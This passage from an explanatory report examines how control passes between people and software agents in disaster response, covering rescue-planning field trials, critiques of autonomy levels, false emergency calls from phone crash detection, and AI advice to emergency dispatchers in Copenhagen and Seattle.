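$$\max \sum_{j,k} x_{jk}\,v_{jk}, \qquad x_{jk} \in \{0,1\}$$

where $x_{jk}$ is 1 if pair *k* goes to target *j*. No target may have more than one pair, and no player may belong to more than one chosen pair. In the second stage, the agent found each player a route that balanced distance against radiation. It planned again whenever players delivered a target or refused an assignment.

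In a computer simulation, this method completed 71 per cent of the tasks and every responder survived. A version that coordinated the responders but did not plan beyond their current tasks completed 65 per cent, and a quarter of the responders survived. When each responder went to the nearest suitable task, they completed 41 per cent and all died. Planning ahead made much more difference to survival than to the number of tasks completed.

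### Results with and without the agent

The field trial had 24 players in three sessions, one without the agent and two with it. A different member of the research team played the commander in each session.

| | Without the agent | With the agent, first session | With the agent, second session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets rescued | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| Average health at the end | 40 | 91 | 72 |
| Lowest health at the end | 0 | 64 | 41 |
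| Commands from headquarters | 89 | 34 | 34 |

The paper gives the number of available targets as 16 in one place and 20 in another, so the team without the agent saved either 50 or 40 per cent of them.

Ramchurn and colleagues argue that a few trials are enough to learn how people deal with such an agent, and they did not seek statistically significant results. That is reasonable, but with only one session without the agent, we cannot tell how much of the difference came from the players or the commander.

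The sessions differed in their interface as well as their planner. The agent's assignments appeared on a separate screen that named the target and the partner, and players could accept or refuse with a tap. The human commander had to type messages that went to everyone. Without the agent, the commander sent 43 assignments. The players discussed only 15 of them, and only two led to a rescue. The players arranged the other six rescues themselves. A human commander with the same assignment screen might have closed much of the gap, but no session tested this.

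### Accepted, refused or ignored

The agent made 52 assignments in its two sessions. Players accepted 24, of which they completed 15, and refused 11. For the remaining 17, the two players either did not reply or did not agree, but they still completed six.

Those six show how a time-out could go wrong. An agent that took silence for refusal would have given the task to somebody else, when the silent player might already have been running towards the target.

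All 11 refusals came when an assignment would have split up an existing team or paired a player with somebody far away. Suggested partners were on average 12 metres apart in accepted assignments and 86 metres apart in refused ones. After nine of the refusals, the next plan let the player stay with his current team. In the other two cases, the player had to refuse again first. The planner gave no weight to keeping a team together, although staying with a partner saves finding another across a campus.

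The agent also changed the commander's work. Most of the commander's messages now warned players about the cloud or guided them around it. In the two sessions, 16 of the 68 commands concerned assignments. Six of these repeated the agent's instruction, five added to it and five overrode it. Once, the agent calculated that the cloud would cover a target before the players arrived. The commander sent them anyway, and they rescued the target because they could run faster than the agent had assumed.

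### The price of a refusal

Ramchurn and colleagues consider the freedom to ask for a new plan one of the system's strengths, but they warn that it could harm performance if left unchecked. When a player refused a target, the planner ruled out every pair that included that player for that target. With two medics and two firefighters, four medic-firefighter pairs can rescue a casualty. If one medic refuses, two pairs remain, and if the other medic also refuses, none do, even though both firefighters are willing to go. After enough refusals, the planner may be unable to produce any plan.

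They suggest that a person at headquarters could ask players to justify their refusals, or discourage them from refusing too often. This would protect the team from a player who wants only easy tasks, but it would also take up the commander's time and could pressure a player with a good reason to refuse, such as exhaustion.

The trial could not show whether the players' refusals or most of the commander's corrections helped, because nobody can know what would have happened without them. Results from DEFACTO's volunteers had already given reason to doubt that human input always improves a plan. Ramchurn and colleagues therefore recommend that the software show people the consequences of a correction, so that they know when to leave a decision to the agent.

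### HAC-ER and the people who judged it

*A Disaster Response System based on Human-Agent Collectives* (Ramchurn, Huynh and colleagues, 2016) describes a larger system that includes the planner, called HAC-ER (Human-Agent Collectives for Emergency Response). One part combines reports from the public into a map of likely emergencies. Operators then use drones to check the reports, and the planner assigns responders to the targets they confirm.

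HAC-ER also records which reports and decisions each plan depends on. Suppose a drone operator marks a water source as a damaged building, and a commander sends a crew there. The record can't show that the report is false, but once somebody notices and corrects it, the software finds the plans that relied on it and alerts the commander. In tests, this took less than a minute. The Electric Elves had no such record of where a flight time or an address had come from.

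For HAC-ER, the researchers changed the system so that the commander saw each assignment first and could alter it before the players received it. The planner also now allowed for refusals in its plans and limited how often a player could refuse in one round. Before a player could refuse, the phone showed the deadline and asked for confirmation.

They compared the two versions in four field games, two for each, with 40 participants in total:

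| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Assignments sent to players | 51 | 39 |
| Accepted | 24 (47 per cent) | 30 (77 per cent) |
| Completed | 21 | 28 |

Players refused only one assignment in the second version. Ramchurn and colleagues report that the rises in acceptance and completion were both statistically significant, but their test treats the 90 assignments as independent, although they came from only four teams. The count also favoured the second version, because the commander had already removed some poor assignments. The agent and the commander drew up as many as 50 assignments between them, and players accepted 60 per cent of that number, which is still more than the 47 per cent accepted in the first version.

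The researchers favour the explanation that putting a person in charge of each assignment made the plans better, but the planner and the phone display had changed too. In a pilot study with the old display, players refused eight plans from the old planner and none from the new one, so better planning probably explains part of the improvement. Approval also causes delays that would hardly show in such a small game. At a large incident, assignments could pile up waiting for a busy commander, and the agent would need a time-out for approvals as well as for questions.

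More than 100 people tried HAC-ER or parts of it, but only focus groups judged the system as a whole. Disaster-response experts, academics and charity volunteers spent 30 to 45 minutes following a scenario based on the 2010 Haiti earthquake, while researchers explained the controls. Most were enthusiastic, but the experts disliked HAC-ER's dependence on mobile networks and smartphones. Participants also pointed out that earthquake response usually takes days, not hours as assumed in HAC-ER. The part that maps public reports was used after the 2015 earthquake in Nepal, but no crew followed the planner's assignments at a real disaster.

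### The case against levels

ORCHID's researchers wanted control to shift freely between people and software. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, questioned whether it was useful to describe such shifts as "more" or "less" autonomy.

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), argue that the word "autonomy" covers two separate properties. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to manage without help, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. A phone that is allowed to call an ambulance without asking, but often mistakes a dropped phone for a fall, has more freedom than its ability justifies. A phone that detects falls reliably but must always ask has the opposite problem. A single scale of autonomy cannot show the difference between them. NASA's early Mars rovers also had too little freedom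 for their ability, because a large team on Earth controlled them closely and left some of their abilities unused.

The older scales of automation also suggest that a machine works at one level at a time, but an agent at a fire might work at several. In the same minute, it might fly a drone by itself, propose routes for the commander to approve, and leave the commander to decide whether a crew enters a building.

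Bradshaw and colleagues argue more broadly that people and machines depend on each other throughout a task. When a machine takes over part of the work, the work left to people changes too. A commander who no longer assigns crews has to monitor the assignments, which is a different skill, and may lack the background to step in when something goes wrong. They therefore want machines that report to people what they are doing and what they will do next.

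In 2012, a task force of the US Defense Science board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view and told the Defense Department to stop trying to define levels of autonomy. Robin Murphy, a roboticist who co-chaired the task force, summarises its alternative in a slide presentation, *Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems and HADR*. Designers should decide separately for each function, such as planning a mission or detecting a fault, what the human does and what the computer does. They should also make trade-offs visible, such as the risk that software that performs best in expected conditions may be brittle in others.

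The two documents are not independent, because the 2013 article draws heavily on the task force's report and David Woods, one of the four people who wrote the article, was a member of the task force.

Murphy adds an example from the 2021 collapse of an apartment block in Surfside, Florida. Crews made about 600 drone flights for four general purposes. Only one of these, mapping, used autonomous flight, and people still had to process the images by hand. The crews chose reliable models that were easy to carry, fly and recharge over the drone with the most advanced obstacle avoidance. Murphy says flying was the easy part, while processing the data and sharing it quickly was hard. More autonomy in the air would have done little to help with that. This is one person's account of one operation, but it comes from actual emergency work.

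### A user who suddenly has to decide

Murphy and Woods had addressed the handover of control before either document appeared. In 2009 they proposed three alternatives to Asimov's laws. The first allows people to deploy a robot only if the robot and the humans who work with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards. The second requires a robot to respond to people in ways that suit their roles. The third gives a robot enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that it can transfer control smoothly to others.

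Murphy and Woods pointed out that abrupt transfers of control had contributed to failures of automated systems. Designers should therefore work out in advance which situations call for a transfer. This can also mean denying control to a human, as when flight software keeps an aircraft within safe limits because a pilot could not react in time. Murphy and Woods also complained that a dependable routine for handling a lost radio signal was still not standard on robots, although the problem was familiar.

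Suppose an agent has directed crews at a fire for 40 minutes when it loses contact with one crew and asks the commander whether to send a second crew into the building. If Bradshaw and colleagues are right, the quality of the answer depends largely on how well the commander has been able to follow the crews until then. If the agent has worked in silence, the commander must find out where everybody is before deciding, which takes time.

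Under the task force's approach, the agent would hand the commander only the decision about the second crew. It would keep tracking the other crews and checking routes, so the commander would not suddenly have to run everything. To make the transfer smooth, as Murphy and Woods require, the agent could bring the second crew to the entrance before it asks. Its question could include the missing crew's last known position, the time left to decide, and what the agent will do if the commander doesn't answer.

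The mathematics of transfer-of-control strategies can express part of this objection. In the earlier worked example, asking the user with a six-minute time-out was worth 6.51. Suppose he has not been following events, so that his decision is worth only 6 instead of 10. The best time-out then falls to two minutes, and asking him is worth 4.35, barely more than the 4 the agent would get by acting at once. Keeping him informed therefore adds about 2.15 to the value of asking, and is worthwhile if the burden of doing so is smaller than that. The designer can include this benefit in the model only by treating the user's decision quality as something the agent's earlier behaviour affects, which Friday's planner did not do.

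### Who decides now

Even if the work is described as teamwork, a live system needs a rule for whose decision counts, because an agent may tell a crew to enter a building while the commander tells the crew to wait.

The objection to levels still allows such a rule, since the strategies of Scerri and colleagues, for instance, contain no levels. The criticism applies more to the assumption that a person can take over a decision in an instant. Bradshaw and colleagues also argue that the idea of a handoff makes little sense when people and software work continuously on a shared task. Their example is analysts and software agents interpreting events on a computer network together. An ambulance call is different, because at some point the phone either dials or does not, and an unconscious user cannot take part in teamwork.

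Such a rule can be very loose. In AtomicOrchid, Ramchurn and colleagues deliberately set no points at which control had to change hands. The agent's assignment stood unless a player refused it or the commander intervened. This worked with a commander who was watching the screen and had little else to do, but an agent whose commander may be out of reach needs instructions set in advance for acting without one.

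Some evidence also favours letting both sides shift control. Frasheri, Cürüklü and colleagues, in *Adaptive Autonomy in a Search and Rescue Scenario* (2018), summarise an earlier comparison in which large teams of simulated robots searched a wilderness for missing people. The teams found the most people when both the robots and the human operator could change the robots' autonomy. They found fewer when only the operator could change it, or when the robots set it themselves and kept it as high as they could. Frasheri and colleagues give the ranking without the numbers, so the advantage may have been small. They also cite a study of simulated wilderness search in which changing the robots' autonomy during the work produced better search paths without adding to the operator's workload.

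Frasheri and colleagues' own experiment involves no humans, but it gives an example of a rule that decides moment by moment whether to ask for help. Simulated fire engines, ambulances and police robots deal with 40 fires on a 30-by-30 grid. Each robot continually calculates its willingness to ask for help, a number between 0 and 1, from factors such as its battery level, equipment and progress. If its battery is too low for the task, it asks for help regardless of the other factors. Fire engines carry 25 units of water, while the fires have an intensity of 75 or 100, so the engines routinely run short. Frasheri and colleagues report steadier results than with a fixed policy on asking. However, the robots ask only other robots, which do not need time to understand the situation.

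### Agreements set in advance

People can address both sides of the argument by choosing the rule before the emergency, when they have time to think. Researchers in the Netherlands who work on rescue robots have developed this idea as *work agreements*. An agreement sets out what the team and its robots or agents may each do, what each must do, and under which conditions.

For example, a commander might agree to let an agent reroute crews around a blocked road and report it afterwards, but require it to ask before sending anyone into a building. If no answer comes within 20 seconds, the crew waits outside. The agent then has a definite rule, and the commander knows what will happen if nobody answers. The crews can know this too, which they couldn't if a planner recalculated the time-out every few seconds.

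Such an agreement is less flexible than a planner, and it can be wrong in a situation nobody foresaw. Waiting outside is a sensible default if the building is empty, but not if the crew can hear somebody calling from the stairs. The team must therefore also agree on who may suspend a rule, and the crew at the door is often best placed to do so. An exercise can show whether people remember the agreement under pressure, and lets them change it before a real fire.

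## Phones and watches that call for help when nobody answers, 2018 to 2026

Phones and watches that detect falls and car crashes follow a rule like a work agreement, which fixes in advance what an agent will do if nobody answers. The device asks the user whether he needs help, waits for a set time, and calls the emergency number if he doesn't reply. Apple introduced fall detection on its watches in 2018, according to The New York Times' *‘My Watch Thinks I’m Dead’* (2023). Google's Pixel phones have detected car crashes since 2019, as Jalopnik's *8 Things Your iPhone Does As You Flip Your Car* notes, and Apple followed in September 2022. The evidence on these devices comes from real use, but most of it comes from the people who receive the calls.

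### How the devices ask and wait

An iPhone detects a crash by checking whether it is in a car and whether the impact was severe. According to Jalopnik, the signs that it is in a car include a Bluetooth link to the vehicle, the rate at which Wi-Fi networks go past, and engine and road noise. Motion sensors measure the impact, up to 256 times the force of gravity. Pixel phones detect crashes using location, motion sensors and nearby sounds. The Apple Watch detects falls from the path of the wrist and the acceleration at impact.

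The table shows what happens next, according to Apple's support pages on crash detection and fall detection, and Google's *Get help in an emergency using your Pixel phone*.

| | iPhone or Apple Watch, car crash | Apple Watch, hard fall | Pixel phone, car crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it asks | Alarm and alert, which the phone also reads aloud | Taps on the wrist, alarm and alert | Vibration, alarm, and a question aloud and on screen |
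| Wait before an automatic call | 10 seconds, then a 30-second countdown | About a minute without movement, then a 30-second countdown | 60 seconds |
| How to cancel | Dismiss the alert | Tap "I'm OK", or "Cancel" during the countdown | Say "Cancel" or press "I'm OK" |
| What the call handler hears | A repeating message that the user was in a severe crash and is not responding, with coordinates | A repeating message that the watch detected a hard fall, with coordinates | A repeating message that a car crash happened, with an approximate location |
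| On by default | Yes | Only if the user has given an age of 55 or over | No |

In the notation of transfer-of-control strategies, with time-outs in seconds, the crash detectors follow H(40)A and H(60)A. The fall detector follows roughly H(90)A while the wearer lies still. If the wearer is moving, it waits for a response and never calls by itself, which is the plain H strategy that Friday started with. Movement is good evidence that somebody is conscious, but a wearer with a head injury may crawl about without being able to use the watch, which then won't call for help.

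A user who needs help can skip the countdown, so it mainly delays help for people who cannot respond. Newser describes a hiker who fell down a mountainside, saw his watch counting down, and tapped the button to call immediately.

If a false call goes through, both makers ask the user to stay on the line and explain. Apple added this advice in April 2023, according to PhoneArena's *Don't hang up on emergency services if your iPhone automatically calls them*.

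### The ski season of 2022 to 2023

In its first winter, Apple's crash detection repeatedly registered skiing as a car crash. The emergency centre in Summit County, Colorado, received 111 automatic crash notifications in November 2022, 338 in December and 524 in January, according to 9NEWS's *911 call center inundated with calls from skiers' Apple devices*. The Colorado Sun reports that 71 notifications came from the county's four ski areas in a single December weekend, none involving an emergency. Dispatchers were getting about 20 automatic calls a day in Vail, 15 to 20 in Pitkin County and 20 to 30 in Grand County.

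Other places also received false calls. The sheriff in Cook County, Minnesota, counted 155 from 1 December, according to Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls*. *This iPhone feature caused nearly 300 false emergency calls* (Mendoza, 2023) reports 276 since September in Nagano Prefecture, Japan. Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency issued a public warning on 20 January, *スマートフォンから自動で 119 番を発信する機能に関する注意喚起について* (2023).

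These skiers could cancel the call, but many never noticed the alarm through a helmet and several layers of clothing. The phones called for help when nobody responded, whether or not the skier had noticed the alarm. Scerri and colleagues had warned that an agent may be unable to detect whether its question has arrived.

Officials also blamed crash detection for a surge in 911 calls at the Bonnaroo music festival in Tennessee in June 2023, but the feature may not have caused the calls, so the episode is poor evidence against it. The local centre received about five times its usual number of calls, and BGR's *iPhones At Bonnaroo Kept Mistaking Dancing For Car Crashes And Calling 911* attributed them to dancing. On Target News later counted close to 1,000 accidental calls in six days, but reported Apple's finding that they were pocket dials. The centre's director had estimated that his appeal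 to switch off crash detection cut the calls by 40 to 60 per cent. If Apple is right, the appeal presumably worked because people took more care with their phones, or the calls were falling anyway.

### A call with nobody speaking

If the user says he is fine, the handler can end the call in seconds, but silence is much harder to deal with. Kobe City Fire Bureau explains in a leaflet for phone owners, *知らないあいだにスマートフォンから119通報しているかも!?*, that when nobody answers, it cannot tell a mistaken call from an unconscious caller and may send people to search the area.

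In Summit County, handlers listened for a voice, found the phone's position on a map, and called back. If nobody picked up, a sheriff's sergeant tried a call and a text message, then passed the location to the ski patrol. On the Sunday The New York Times visited, 11 of the 30 calls before noon were crash notifications. The sergeant received seven referrals and passed four to the patrol. The same handlers were trying to get an ambulance through heavy traffic to a 78-year-old driver who was struggling to breathe.

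Checking one false call takes about 20 minutes, according to a BBC figure cited in SMARTmania's *Falešné hovory přetěžují tísňové linky. Na vině jsou chytré telefony*. At that rate, Summit County's January calls would have taken about 175 hours, roughly a month's work for one person. The director of the Summit County centre also worried that her staff were growing numb to the alarms, which would make them worse at recognising a real one. In CTV News' *Apple crash detection feature causing false alarms for B.C. Search and Rescue*, a rescuer said that a helicopter rescue call costs British Columbia upwards of $10,000.

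Summit County checked every automatic call, but in neighbouring Grand County, Sheriff Brett Schroetlin decided in late December 2022 that handlers should ignore those from the slopes if nobody was on the line. None of these calls had yet been a real emergency, and he expected a passer-by to report any serious fall. A dispatch supervisor in Utah, quoted by AppleInsider, wanted skiers to leave the feature on because somebody could hit a tree and lie unconscious out of sight.

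The sheriff's record is weaker support than it sounds because, like Friday's run of meetings without a serious mistake, it doesn't rule out rare failures. If his staff had checked 500 silent calls and found no emergency, the true rate of emergencies could still be as high as about one in 170. At 25 such calls a day, that would be about one unconscious skier a week, though the real figure is probably far lower.

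### Documented rescues

Phones have reported real crashes as well as false ones. In August 2023, an iPhone alerted the emergency services after a crash in rural Ontario that broke the driver's femurs, pelvis and neck, according to India Today NE's *Apple iPhone's Crash Detection feature saves life of injured driver*. At Vail, two phones reported the same car crash in December 2022. In 2026, an iPhone alerted the fire department in the rural municipality of Taché, Manitoba, to a burning wreck of two trucks on the Trans-Canada Highway. HeadTopics' *iPhone crash detection feature causes false alarm surge for rural Manitoba fire* reports that the crew was already on its way when the first person called 911.

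An iPhone also sent an alert after a sightseeing helicopter crashed near Mount Aso in Japan, according to the OECD's *AI Crash Detection on Smartphones Enables Rapid Rescue After Japan Helicopter Crash* (2026). Apple designed the feature for cars. A stricter test of whether the phone is in a car would have prevented many of the calls from skiers' phones, but it might also have blocked this alert.

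It is hard to know how much difference each alert made. In Manitoba somebody else called soon afterwards, so the phone saved some minutes. Without the alert, the driver in Ontario might have gone undiscovered for much longer.

The Finnish research centre VTT estimated the overall benefit of eCall, a European in-car system that calls the emergency number after a crash or when somebody presses a button. According to Dawn.fi's *Tutkimus* (2026), VTT found that automatic calls prevented about one road death in Finland from 2019 to 2023. About one car or van in eight has the system, and VTT expects it to save one life a year as it spreads. Four in five eCalls were unfounded. The share was 94 per cent for calls made by pressing the button, so the automatic calls must have been more reliable.

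Latvia's ambulance service received 212 eCalls from the fire and rescue service in 2026, according to Jauns.lv's *Piecus gadus vecs bērns ar šīs pogas palīdzību izglāba tēva dzīvību*. Medics treated patients in 29 cases. In 98, they found no patient, could not establish the location, or found no grounds for the call. An eCall automatically sends the car's location and other information about the accident, but in an earlier case, the dispatcher learned by questioning a five-year-old in a car in a ditch that his father was lying there and not responding.

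### Why the calls do not give an error rate

The department in Taché received 12 iPhone alerts in 2026, and four were real. That share does not measure how well the phones detect crashes.

A detector's *sensitivity* is the share of real emergencies for which it raises the alarm. Calculating it requires a count of the crashes the phone missed, which never appear in its call records. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless events that set it off, so calculating it requires a count that includes every dropped phone and tumble in the snow the device correctly ignored. Alarms that users cancel don't reach the call centre either. Apple's phones discard the sensor data after they detect a crash, unless the user has agreed to share it. Some centres cannot count the false calls they do receive. The Durango Herald reports that the centre in Durango, Colorado, does not sort calls by source.

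Individual misses are also hard to classify. A London spin instructor told The New York Times that her watch regularly mistook her classes for accidents but did nothing when she fell hard while running for a bus. She got up again, so an automatic call would have been wrong, but it is unclear whether the watch should have asked if she needed help.

Most calls can be false even if the detector is very good. Suppose that phones in one region register a million hard jolts in a winter, and that 100 of these are accidents that leave the user unable to call. The phones raise the alarm for 95 of those accidents, but also for one in every 1,000 harmless jolts, or about 1,000 false alarms. If nobody cancels an alarm, the call centre receives about 1,095 calls, of which 91 per cent are false, although the phones have judged 99.9 per cent of all jolts correctly.

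If the phones detected all 100 accidents, the share of calls that were for real accidents would rise only from 8.7 to 9.1 per cent. Halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 16 per cent.

The share also depends heavily on where people carry their phones. If the same 100 accidents occurred among only 100,000 jolts, the phones would raise about 100 false alarms, and nearly half the calls would be real. This may be why official figures differ so much, even if the phones work equally well in each place. Okayama City's *意図しない自動１１９番通報が増えています* (2023) counts 39 automatic calls from October 2022 to January 2023, about 80 per cent of them unintended. About one in five was therefore intended or needed, compared with none of the 71 on Summit County's slopes.

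### What a longer countdown gains and loses

Unhurt users can cancel a false alarm during the countdown. To continue the example, suppose that 80 per cent of them notice the countdown, and that those who do take an average of 15 seconds to cancel, with exponentially distributed times. On a ski slope, suppose that only 10 per cent notice it.

| Wait | False calls if 80% notice | Share of calls that are real | False calls if 10% notice | Share of calls that are real |
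|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 411 | 18.8% | 926 | 9.3% |
| 40 seconds | 256 | 27.1% | 907 | 9.5% |
| 60 seconds | 215 | 30.7% | 902 | 9.5% |

When most users notice the alarm, waiting 40 seconds instead of 20 prevents 155 false calls but delays the call for each of the 95 injured users by 20 seconds, or about 32 minutes in total. Waiting 60 seconds adds the same delay again and prevents only 41 more false calls. On the slope, waiting 40 seconds instead of 20 prevents only 19 false calls.

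The shares in the table are also the probability that a silent user needs help. Waiting longer raises this probability much only if most unhurt users hear the question. A louder alarm, or one that a skier can feel through a jacket, would help more than any extra waiting.

A twenty-second delay matters little to somebody with a broken leg but may matter to a driver who has stopped breathing, and a phone in a burning car may fail before it can call. False calls can also delay help, because they occupy handlers whom other callers need. At three minutes each, the 155 calls would take nearly eight hours of handlers' time. The earlier formula for the best time-out could balance these harms, but it requires data on how quickly unhurt users cancel, which the makers are best placed to collect.

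### Changes by Apple and the emergency services

Apple worked on the detector first. It told CTV News that it had introduced updates in December 2022 after working with rescuers in British Columbia. That month, the sheriff of Summit County said that an update Apple had told him about had not changed his numbers, and they rose again in January. More skiers, or more new phones after Christmas, may explain the rise, so it does not prove that the updates failed. In mid-January, Apple sent four people to watch the county's dispatchers for a day.

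Apple also lengthened the wait. An earlier version of its crash detection page describes a 10-second alert followed by a 10-second countdown, and the current version extends the countdown to 30 seconds. The page gives no date or reason for the change, so outsiders cannot compare the calls before and after it.

By 2026, fire departments were complaining more about phones left on car roofs than about skiers. Salaz, in *Rist Canyon Volunteer Fire Department Warns of False Automated 911 Alerts*, calls this the classic case. The phone falls from the moving car and hits the road hard, so its sensors register something very like a crash. The owner has driven on and cannot hear the alarm, so even a longer countdown would not prevent the call.

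Her department in Colorado gets about five false alarms from phones and cars for every real emergency, and its volunteers still respond to every alert. In Taché, where alerts rose from four in 2024 to eight in 2025 and 12 in 2026, the fire chief stopped sending a full team because he did not want 45 people searching a ditch for a phone. He still advises owners to keep the feature on. When a third of the alerts are real, sending a small crew is a sensible option between ignoring them and sending everyone, but the full team will arrive later at a crash like the one on the Trans-Canada Highway.

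## Software in emergency call centres, 2018 to 2026

The handlers who take automatic calls from phones and cars also use software. Some of it only advises dispatchers, analysing a call as they talk and displaying suggestions they can ignore. Other software talks to callers and decides whether they need to speak to a person. Emergency centres use both kinds on real calls. A randomised trial in Copenhagen measured how much advice changed what dispatchers did.

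### An alert for cardiac arrest

In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood, but a bystander can keep some of it moving by pressing on the patient's chest until an ambulance arrives. A dispatcher can talk the caller through this, but the dispatcher has to recognise the arrest first, often from a frightened relative's description. Copenhagen's dispatchers, most of them nurses, recognised about 77 per cent of arrests during the call.

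The software turns the conversation into text. Once a second, a classifier estimates how likely a cardiac arrest is, given everything said so far. If the estimate passes a threshold, an alert appears on the dispatcher's screen. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* uses the software as a case study because its alerts come with no explanation.

The researchers first ran the model on old recordings (108,607, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a 2025 review). The model flagged 84.1 per cent of the cardiac arrests, about ten percentage points more than the dispatchers had recognised, and did not flag 97.3 per cent of the other calls. This test could not show how dispatchers would have responded to the alerts.

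In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested whether a model's alerts helped dispatchers recognise cardiac arrest on live calls from September 2018 to December 2019. The model suspected an arrest in 5,242 calls, and each time a program randomly decided whether the dispatcher would see the alert. After checking the national register of cardiac arrests, the researchers excluded false alarms, calls in which somebody had already started chest compressions, and a few other groups, which left 654 calls about confirmed arrests.

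| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time to CPR instructions | 2.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

The difference in recognition was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.15). The paper reports no confidence interval, but the counts imply one from about −1.6 to +6.8 percentage points. The alert may therefore have had no effect or prevented most of the misses.

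### Why a good model changed so little

The model flagged 85.0 per cent of the 1,110 confirmed cardiac arrests among the calls it processed, while the dispatchers recognised 77.5 per cent. On average, it raised its alert about 20 seconds before the dispatchers recognised the arrest.

But dispatchers would have recognised most of the cardiac arrests the software flagged anyway. Those who did not see the alert recognised 90.5 per cent of them, so even if dispatchers had followed every alert, the rate could have risen by only 9.5 percentage points. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of ten points. If the alert had prevented half of the misses, a trial of this size would have had only about a two-in-three chance of detecting the effect.

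Dispatchers also had reason to doubt the alert, because about 82 per cent of the alerts in the trial were false. In nearly two thirds of the false alarms, the caller got the full response for a cardiac arrest anyway. In the remaining 1,519, following the alert would have sent an ambulance and a doctor's car that the dispatcher had not thought necessary. Across both groups, the model flagged 54 confirmed arrests that the dispatcher missed. So when the two disagreed in this way, the model was right roughly once in 29 times.

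Obeying every alert would have meant 28 extra full responses for each extra cardiac arrest recognised, and would have raised the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens during the trial by 2.7 per cent. Whether that is justified depends on how often recognising an arrest during the call saves the patient. If it saves one patient in 20, an invented figure, each life saved would require about 560 extra responses. A city with spare ambulances might well accept that.

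Under the protocol, dispatchers could only ignore the alert or send the full response immediately. A middle option would be to ask the caller again whether the patient is breathing normally. At odds of one in 29, a ten-second question is easier to justify than sending a doctor's car. An alert that showed which of the caller's words had triggered it might also help, because the dispatcher could check them. The trial did not test either idea.

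Blomberg and colleagues think in hindsight that they should have trained the dispatchers better. They also point out that the same dispatchers took calls with and without the alert, so anything the dispatchers learned from it would have improved the results in both groups. The servers were also too small, and about a quarter of all calls went unanalysed. A dispatcher who saw no alert could not tell whether the model had found nothing or was not running.

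There is little later evidence on this use. A July 2026 systematic review with nearly the same title as the earlier one, *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, includes only three studies on recognising cardiac arrests in calls and organising the response.

### Prompts that send callers away from an ambulance

Seattle's fire department uses advisory software from Corti, the Danish company behind the Copenhagen model. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that since December 2023 the software has analysed every medical 911 call and prompted dispatchers to transfer some callers to nurses at a call centre in Texas. The city's ambulance contractor runs this nurse line for people with minor problems. Dispatchers may ignore the prompts without penalty.

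While a mistaken alert in Copenhagen could send an ambulance needlessly, a mistaken prompt in Seattle could delay one for hours, because the usual limits on response times do not apply to callers on the nurse line. In 2022 a retiree, Pamela Hogan, waited more than ten hours after being transferred to that line and was later found dead in her apartment. Her estate is suing. The prompts did not exist yet, so the case is evidence about the danger of a wrong transfer, not about the software.

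Seattle's dispatchers seem to have followed the software's advice. Corti credited its technology with a 50 per cent increase in transfers to the nurse line, a figure the fire department later corrected to 32 per cent. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much of the increase came from the prompts. The department's medical director, Michael Sayre, who also worked on the Copenhagen trial, had hoped that dispatchers would come to use the line at more similar rates. They did not, perhaps because some followed the prompts and others ignored them.

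A rise in transfers also does not show whether the right people were transferred. Finding out would require counting the people who turned out to need an ambulance and measuring how long they waited for it. The department told Beekman that it had no figures on outcomes, and the city was not tracking the waits. Sayre nevertheless said in 2025 that the next step was to switch the software on for more serious calls.

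Callers did not know about any of this. In 2019, a city technology officer had warned the department that such software could treat people unequally, and recommended that it plan to share details with the public. Her recommendations apparently led to almost no action, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls*. FireRescue1 reports that after a council committee questioned fire officials in September 2026, its chair told the press that closer oversight of ambulances ordered through the nurse line was "the main to-do item".

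### Voice agents on the non-emergency line

Many American emergency centres have a non-emergency number as well as 911, and the same staff often answer both. Since 911 calls come first, someone who wants to report a parked car may spend minutes on hold. In 2025 and 2026 a growing number of centres put a voice agent, software that holds a spoken conversation with the caller, on the non-emergency line.

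Fairfax County (2025), in Virginia, announced a test in August 2025. The Tri-Cities area of Washington state followed in January 2026, according to Government Technology, and San Diego County by March. FOX 9's *Anoka County AI* describes a Minnesota centre's preparations to start in May. Salt Lake County, whose centre takes about 600,000 non-emergency calls a year, plans to launch its AI agent on 4 December, according to KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*. One vendor, Aurelian, claims to have more than 60 agencies as customers, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*.

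Centres and vendors publish the share of calls that the agent handles alone more often than any other figure. Figueroa (2026), in *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI*, and the vendor, Motorola Solutions, give it for San Diego. Police1's *How AI is helping a Nevada police department reduce non-emergency dispatch calls*, part of a sponsored series, gives it for Sparks. WTKR's *Norfolk uses artificial intelligence to handle thousands of non-emergency calls* gives it for Norfolk, Virginia. Taylor's *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%* gives it for Craighead County, Arkansas, based on a local television report.

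| Centre | Share of calls | Period | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego County | almost 20% | First week | Sheriff's office |
| San Diego County | 71% "deflection rate" | Not stated | Vendor |
| Sparks | 25% | First two weeks | Police department |
| Norfolk | Over 40% | October 2026 | Centre's manager |
| Craighead County | 56% | 30 days, after the first weeks | Local television |

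The two figures for San Diego may both be correct. The vendor does not define "deflection", and the term might include calls that the agent sends to the sheriff's remote human dispatchers. The agent may also have improved after its first week. The sources also differ on the number of calls, which Motorola Solutions puts at 250,000 a year and Government Technology at up to 400,000.

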